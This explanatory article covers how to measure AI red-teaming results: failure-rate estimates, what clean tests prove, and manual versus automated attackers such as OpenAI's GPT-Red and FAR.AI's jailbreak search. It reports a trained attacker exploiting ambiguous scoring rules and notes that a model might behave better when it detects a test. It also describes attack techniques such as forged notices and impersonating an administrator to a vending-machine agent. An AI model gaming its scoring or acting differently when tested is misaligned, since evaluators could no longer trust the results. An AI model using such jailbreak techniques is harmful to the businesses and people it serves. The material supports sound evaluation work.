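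The larger problem is that testers copy each other, so their successes are not independent. Suppose 8 of the 12 one-off techniques appear on a discussion board, and another tester successfully copies each one once. The team now has 208 successes, but only 4 techniques that appear once. The estimate falls from 6 percent to 2 percent, although nobody has tried anything new.

A tester who reuses her best attack, like the Arena participant with 63 near-identical successes, would distort the estimate in the same way. The team can limit this by counting each technique once per tester, and can limit copying by keeping testers apart until they finish. Even then, the testers may have learned the same techniques from the same websites. Prizes for novelty could distort the estimate in the other direction by encouraging testers to drop techniques after one success.

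The estimate also applies only to more of the same testing. If every successful attack came from English chat, the estimate can't be used to predict what the team would find in product reviews, or what a team with different skills would find in English chat.

### What finding nothing proves

A red team may also report that it found no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence such a result provides. The calculation first covers a fixed set of prompts, each sent once, and assumes that the results are independent.

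Suppose a developer claims that an update has halved the rate at which a model gives harmful replies, from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. A tester sends 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and gets no harmful replies. If the true rate is still 0.1 percent, the chance of this is 0.999^520, or 59 percent. If the rate is 0.05 percent, the chance is 0.9995^520, or 77 percent. The evidence in the result is the ratio between these chances, called the likelihood ratio:

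Λ = [(1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005)]^520 = 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would mean that the clean result favours neither rate. The smaller the ratio, the more strongly the result favours the lower rate. After 520 clean prompts, a reader who initially thought the two rates equally likely should lower her probability for the higher one only slightly, from 50 to 44 percent.

If the developer claims instead to have cut the rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the same 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.07, which lowers the reader's probability for the 1 percent rate from 50 percent to 7 percent. A clean result is stronger evidence against a failure the more likely the test was to reveal it.

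The table uses Kaur's figures to show how quickly the required number of prompts grows. The last column gives the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds of a given rate, compared with half that rate, to a tenth of what they were before the test.

| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
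| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

A clean result, like a series of failed reruns, always supports an upper limit on the harm rate. If 520 prompts produce no harmful replies, the rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. The shop may accept that limit for excessive discounts, but the test can't rule out a rate of one in 200, which would be far too high for instructions that could help someone cause mass casualties.

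Even one failure in 520 attempts can be evidence for a lower failure rate, depending on which rates are compared. It favours 0.5 percent over 1 percent by about seven to one, because at 1 percent the tester should have seen about five failures. Between 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it favours the higher rate, but only by about three to two. Kaur treats whether the model can produce the harmful output at all as a separate question. A failure that the tester can reproduce shows that it can, but if the failure is rare, even a long series of clean results is little evidence that it cannot.

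### When the trials are not independent

These calculations count every prompt as separate evidence, but test sets often contain families of similar prompts. A model that refuses one forged notice will probably refuse a close paraphrase, so the second refusal adds little. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth roughly 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

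Drawing several replies to each prompt causes similar confusion. Anthropic drew five replies from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and reported that 4 of the prompts had produced a harmful reply. Users receive single replies, but as Kaur points out, Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640.

Manual red-teaming violates the assumption even more, because a skilled tester chooses each message in light of the last reply. If the shop's tester sends 100 messages in a day without finding a failure, all 100 may follow from one wrong guess she made at the start, so they don't count as 100 independent trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial would need another tester who knows nothing of the first attempt.

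A single failed red-teaming campaign can still be strong evidence that an agent is safe. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a tester's campaign succeeds against an unsafe agent, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for a failed campaign is (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). In Kaur's illustrative example, *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, so the ratio is 0.11. A tester would need about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list to get as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1 percent. But if the tester is so good, or the standard for success so loose, that she also breaks acceptable agents 85 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.67 and her failure is only weak evidence of safety.

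Testers rarely know either number. Kaur suggests estimating *q*₁ with a positive control, a system that is known to have the fault. The shop could give ten testers its old agent, which falls for forged notices, without telling them about the weakness. If nine of them find a way to get a forbidden sale, *q*₁ is around 0.9 for faults about as hard to find as that one. A subtler fault could have a much lower *q*₁. Estimating *q*₀ is even harder, because the shop would need an agent it already knew to be acceptable. The control would also be misleading if the new agent behaved better whenever it detected a test.

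Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 scenarios, but the strength of this evidence depends on what counts as one test. The model received about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 324 per scenario. If these were independent trials, 324 failures would put the success rate of such attempts below about 0.9 percent in a typical unbroken scenario. But many of them were one person's successive revisions of one idea. If each person's attempts on a scenario count as one campaign, a scenario saw at most 130 to 160 campaigns, the number of people who attacked most of the models, and probably far fewer serious ones. Nobody has measured how often such a campaign finds a weakness that exists. Kaur considers the value of adaptive testing for rare harms the most important open question for the analysis.

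Even a large number of independent trials supports a claim only about the kind of input that the testers used. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks with 9,089 messages from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' messages. Most of the users were not attempting attacks, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. But without some reason to think that a model responds similarly to both kinds of input, finding no failures on one kind does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate for the other.

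Suppose the tester and her colleague try all six techniques for all ten behaviours in English chat and no longer get a forbidden result. They have covered 60 of the shop's 240 combinations. She can tell the manager how many separate campaigns that result is based on and what share of them found the fault in the old agent. Her report should list product reviews, supplier emails and chat in other languages as "not tested".

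## How manual testing compares with systematic automated evaluation

The tester and her colleague left 180 of the shop's 240 combinations untested, and the manager asks whether a program could try those overnight. It probably could, but what he would learn depends on the program. Some programs only resend old attacks, some combine published techniques, and some write new attacks in response to what the target does.

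### Replaying, searching and adapting

Automatically replaying a fixed set of attacks, such as those saved from the Arena, is a form of regression testing. It is easy to run and repeat, but it can find only the failures that those attacks trigger.

A search program combines known techniques in new ways. For the shop's agent, it might take the forged notice, add an invented history of earlier discounts, translate the result into Spanish and send a fixed follow-up message. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a search like this by the research organisation FAR.AI. It uses 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums, which combine in more than 100 million ways. Such searches also produce many attempts that need judging. Franco (2026) ran four families of known techniques against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in hundreds of thousands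 of attempts, and three judge models rechecked every apparent success.

A trained attacker is a model that learns to attack through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for each success. OpenAI compares the way an earlier attacker learned to how people work, because they also try strategies, learn from the outcomes and repeat what succeeds. OpenAI's current attacker is GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training as the largest documented training run for the safety of language models.

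GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. In each training exercise, it received a goal, such as sending private data to an outside address, and a place to write, such as one search result that the target model would read. It could test drafts on the target and revise them based on the target's response before submitting a final attack. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red if that attack worked and obeyed the rules of the exercise, and rewarded the target if it resisted and finished its original task. Both models kept learning, so GPT-Red had to keep finding new attacks. In early experiments with one opponent, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many models, which pushed it to look for the weaknesses of each.

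| | Repeatability | Cost | What it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying saved attacks | Identical inputs every time | Low | Failures that the saved attacks trigger |
| Searching known techniques | Same combinations, if the tester keeps a list | Grows with the number of combinations | New combinations of known techniques |
| Trained attacker | New attacks each time, and only the model's owner can run it | Very high for training, much lower afterwards | New techniques, for goals that people set |
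| People | New attacks each time, which depend on who takes part | Wages or prizes for every round | New techniques, goals and settings |

Automated attackers have only recently become a plausible source of new techniques. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that such attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. But GPT-Red's training produced a new technique, forged reasoning, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research group discovered it at about the same time.

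### Automation on a puzzle website

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared people who used programs with people who didn't. The researchers work at Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, a website of security puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the user has to get a language model to reveal a hidden string. The data cover 1,674 users, 30 puzzles and 214,271 attempts over 400 days. The website can check whether the user has the string, so judging errors are a minor concern.

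Users who automated any of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for users who worked only by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, though often with only a handful of automated cases. These rates treat all of a user's attempts at one puzzle as a single trial. When each attempt is counted separately, the overall success rate was only about 2 percent.

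Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions averaged 8. If eight independent manual attempts succeed 47.6 percent of the time, each has about an 8 percent chance, and at least one of 472 such attempts would almost always succeed. Each automated attempt was much less likely to succeed than this, so automation's lead probably comes from making more attempts. The calculation is rough because users could have several sessions on the same puzzle and tended to use automation on the harder ones.

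The comparison also partly measures persistence. Someone who sent three messages and lost interest counted as a manual failure, while people who write a program to solve a puzzle usually intend to finish it. Mulla and colleagues also classified sessions partly by their number of requests. They initially labelled those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so a program that succeeded on its fifth request could be counted as manual.

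They recommend that people think of promising attacks and use programs to try out variations. This is plausible, but their data don't show that it works best. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1 percent of their puzzles, compared with 76.9 percent for users who only automated. The mixed group may have done worse because its users turned to programs after failing by hand, which would mean their puzzles were harder.

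When people did succeed by hand, they were usually faster. The median manual solution took 1.5 minutes and the median automated one 11.6 minutes. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, although their medians imply nearly eight times. The manual solutions may also have been for easier puzzles, since few people would write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. One user got a hidden string on the twelfth attempt by asking for the answer to a riddle. On another puzzle, a program failed 613 times to get data from a restricted table before a request with a misspelt table name worked, and a person would probably have given up long before then.

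### GPT-Red and the Arena's participants

OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a much wider gap. On a replica of the Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, the model GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and people in 13 percent. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

It is unclear what the 13 percent measures. The announcement describes both figures as shares of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average attack success rate. Neither account explains how OpenAI calculated the human figure or how many attempts it covers. It can't be the share of attempts that succeeded against GPT-5.1 in the competition, because that share did not exceed 8.5 percent for any model.

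The 13 percent figure for humans may come from replaying old attacks. Wallace and colleagues started from the Arena's dataset of human attacks and had GPT-Red write a replacement for each one. If they then ran the original attacks on GPT-5.1 for comparison, the human figure mostly measures how well attacks written for other models transfer to GPT-5.1, whereas GPT-Red could tailor its attacks to that model. However, the announcement says that both people and GPT-Red proposed attacks against GPT-5.1.

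OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5, which did not have GPT-Red's special training, are some evidence for the replay explanation. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write one attack without testing it on the target, and substantially better when it could test drafts first. Arena participants could also test drafts, so if they had refined their attacks on GPT-5.1, it would be surprising for GPT-5.5's untested attacks to do equally well. The results also suggest that part of GPT-Red's advantage comes from access to the target and the rest from its training.

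OpenAI scores only the attack that GPT-Red finally submits, whereas the Arena counted every draft as an attempt. A person who wrote 30 drafts to get one working attack would have a success rate of 3 percent under the Arena's rule and 100 percent under OpenAI's. GPT-Red's testing tool can also return a judge's feedback on each draft and the target's token probabilities. Participants in the Arena saw only the agent's response until they submitted an attack for judging.

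Anyone could enter the Arena, so the human side was not a team of experts either. GPT-5.1 was added only in the second wave and received the fewest attempts of any model. The human average therefore shows little about what the best participants could do with as many tries as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues say the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

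The comparison with GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the training works, because both models had the same tools. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress. Each model had three runs.

GPT-Red also attacked a live agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It used invented details to pose as a trusted administrator, much like the shop tester's forged notice. But people had chosen the agent and the three goals.

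### Evidence in favour of human attackers

For an older study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), researchers at the data company Scale AI hired expert red-teamers to hold conversations with models protected by four defences. The paper reports that the experts succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks. Multi-turn jailbreaks also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from a model after training meant to remove it.

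Few automated attacks at the time used more than one message, so the study can't separate the experts' skill from the advantage of a longer conversation. Cisco's later tests of 15 models show that this advantage can be large. On GPT-5.4, single-turn attacks succeeded 2.7 percent of the time and multi-turn attacks 24.7 percent. But on Amazon's three Nova models, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single-turn ones.

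*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against human attackers and three automated methods: reinforcement learning, search, and a technique that uses the model's internal calculations to improve the attack. The human attackers beat defences with reported attack success rates near zero. Because the automated methods also adapted to the defences, the study is stronger evidence that adaptive attacks outperform fixed ones than that people outperform programs.

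Experts have also kept succeeding against commercial systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every frontier system it tested, though finding them has become much harder. The team may use software in its attacks, so this is evidence of what dedicated experts can do, but not necessarily by hand.

### Random combinations and an expert's choices

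FAR.AI's leaderboard tests how much human judgement adds to an automated search. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of their building blocks at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Both sets covered 23 basic strategies about evenly. The red-teamer paired the strategies only with personas, encodings and follow-ups that tend to work in practice.

The researchers ran all 1,500 combinations on four models, using requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, and continued only if it succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set in at least one domain.

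| Universal jailbreaks found in July 2026 | 1,000 random combinations | 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's set was half the size of the random set, so the expert's advantage is larger when measured by rate than by raw count. The expert's combinations were universal about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

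On these two models, both sets of combinations did best in the same domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively but didn't uncover different kinds of vulnerability. However, the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks and didn't tailor the combinations to any model, so there was little chance of discovering anything different. One person's experience greatly improved an automated search in this experiment, but we can't tell from it what that person could have achieved in a live conversation.

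The counts may also be too low. When people labelled 600 responses, the automated judge turned out to have missed 23.6 percent of the successes, while counting only 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. With that miss rate, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would score about 76 percent on average, barely enough to count as universal. In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so a perfect attack would score about 67 percent and usually not count as universal. This may help explain why neither search found a universal biology jailbreak on Grok 4.5.

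Missed successes are a less likely explanation for the zeros on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The labelled responses included 200 chosen at random from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review none was a real success. But the zeros apply only to fixed attacks, because Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adapt to the target's replies. They say these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

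### Cost per universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues also estimate how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The average cost per universal jailbreak found was $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This measure is useful because it combines how often attacks succeed with how many attempts an attacker needs. A success rate per attempt ignores the number of attempts, even though persistent attackers benefit from making more of them.

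A second estimate is for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, and it counts near-duplicates as less than full discoveries. It is roughly the price of an attempt, multiplied by the attempts needed to test each combination and the number of combinations tested before one works. In the four domains where the random search found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, this cost ranged from $102 to $206, assuming the attacker first tries each combination on eight requests and tests only the promising combinations further. Without this first step, it would be $719 to $954. The models' ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions, so the measure is more useful for comparing models than for pricing a jailbreak.

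The estimate covers only what the attacker pays for access to the model. If a developer halved its prices, its model would look half as expensive to break, even though its safeguards hadn't changed. The estimate also assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and it leaves out the expert's wages. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, compared with three in four of the expert's, so an attacker who hired the expert would spend much less on queries and more on labour.

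The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is "more than $14,200". FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that the search found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This is a lower limit calculated from an unsuccessful search, not the price of breaking these models. Grok 4.5 has the same limit in biology, so the figure mainly reflects the size of the test. If a search of ten times as many combinations also found nothing, the limit would rise about tenfold. The limit applies only to random search with these building blocks, and an attacker with a better method might spend far less.

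### What a fair comparison would require

Automated attackers partly owe their success to people. Most of FAR.AI's building blocks came from techniques people had published, and GPT-Red began as a model that had presumably been trained on a lot of text about such techniques. This doesn't make either tool less useful to a developer, but a program that outperforms people by using their published techniques may have no replacements once developers block them.

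The organisations that run these comparisons also have a stake in the results. Dreadnode ran the website, chose the puzzles and decided which sessions counted as automated. OpenAI built GPT-Red, the target and the replica of the Arena, and outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. Their figures may be right, but an independent organiser could remove some of the doubt by choosing a target that neither side had practised on and hiding the source of each attack from the judges.

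The organiser would also have to decide what to keep equal between people and programs. Equal numbers of attempts favour people, who can think for several minutes about each one, while equal hours favour programs, which can make thousands of attempts. Suppose the shop gives its tester and a rented program a day each and the same list of forbidden outcomes. It could record how many outcomes each achieves after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, after each hour, and for each $100 spent, including wages. The tester might lead after ten attempts and the program by the end of the day. Both results would be useful, because some attackers lose more than others when an attempt fails.

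### Turning a person's finding into an automated test

People can notice failures that nobody had thought to test for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes how red-teamers found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to. A test that checked only the words of a reply would have missed this. Once someone has noticed the problem, a developer can play recordings of many speakers to each new version and have a program measure how closely the replies match their voices.

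OpenAI wants automated tests as well as human ones because human exercises take a long time to design and run, and they don't produce enough varied attacks to train a model on. Judging by the exercises OpenAI built for GPT-Red, an automated version needs a task for the target, a place for the attacker's text, a goal for the attacker and a rule for scoring the result. For the shop, the target's task might be to answer a customer. The attacker would write in the chat window and try to get a sale at 60 percent off, and the existing price check would score the result.

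The developer must then decide whether to keep the human-written attack or generate a new one for the same scenario. OpenAI tried both options on GPT-5.6 with the Arena's scenarios. When it replayed the human attacks, none succeeded, although one was wrongly graded as a success. When it kept the scenarios but let GPT-Red write new attacks, just under 4 percent succeeded. A developer with only the human attacks could have concluded that the model was immune to attack in these scenarios.

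OpenAI also avoided testing GPT-5.6 on attacks used to train it. It measured how often a set of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. This makes the test harder than a random split would, but the attacks still come from a single attacker.

Every conversion of manual attacks into automated tests loses something. A saved message can't be adapted to the agent's replies. A list of techniques preserves the ideas but not the skill of combining them, and the gap between 6 and 77 percent on Grok 4.5 suggests how much that skill can matter. Timm and colleagues also rewrote published attacks to work with any request, partly because developers block the exact texts that circulate online, but this rewriting may remove what made an attack effective.

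A fixed rule for success also limits what the test can detect. The shop's price check catches a lamp sold at 60 percent off, but not an agent that refuses the discount and then reveals another customer's address. The tester would notice the disclosure if she read the transcript.

A trained attacker can exploit the rule as well. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the target was told not to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker prompted it to reply in Chinese, which the scoring program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly used ambiguities like this. A program could therefore count hundreds of successes against the shop's agent that the shop would not consider breaches. Before anyone acts on the count, the tester should read a sample of the successes, and some of the failures in case the rule missed a breach more serious than a discount.
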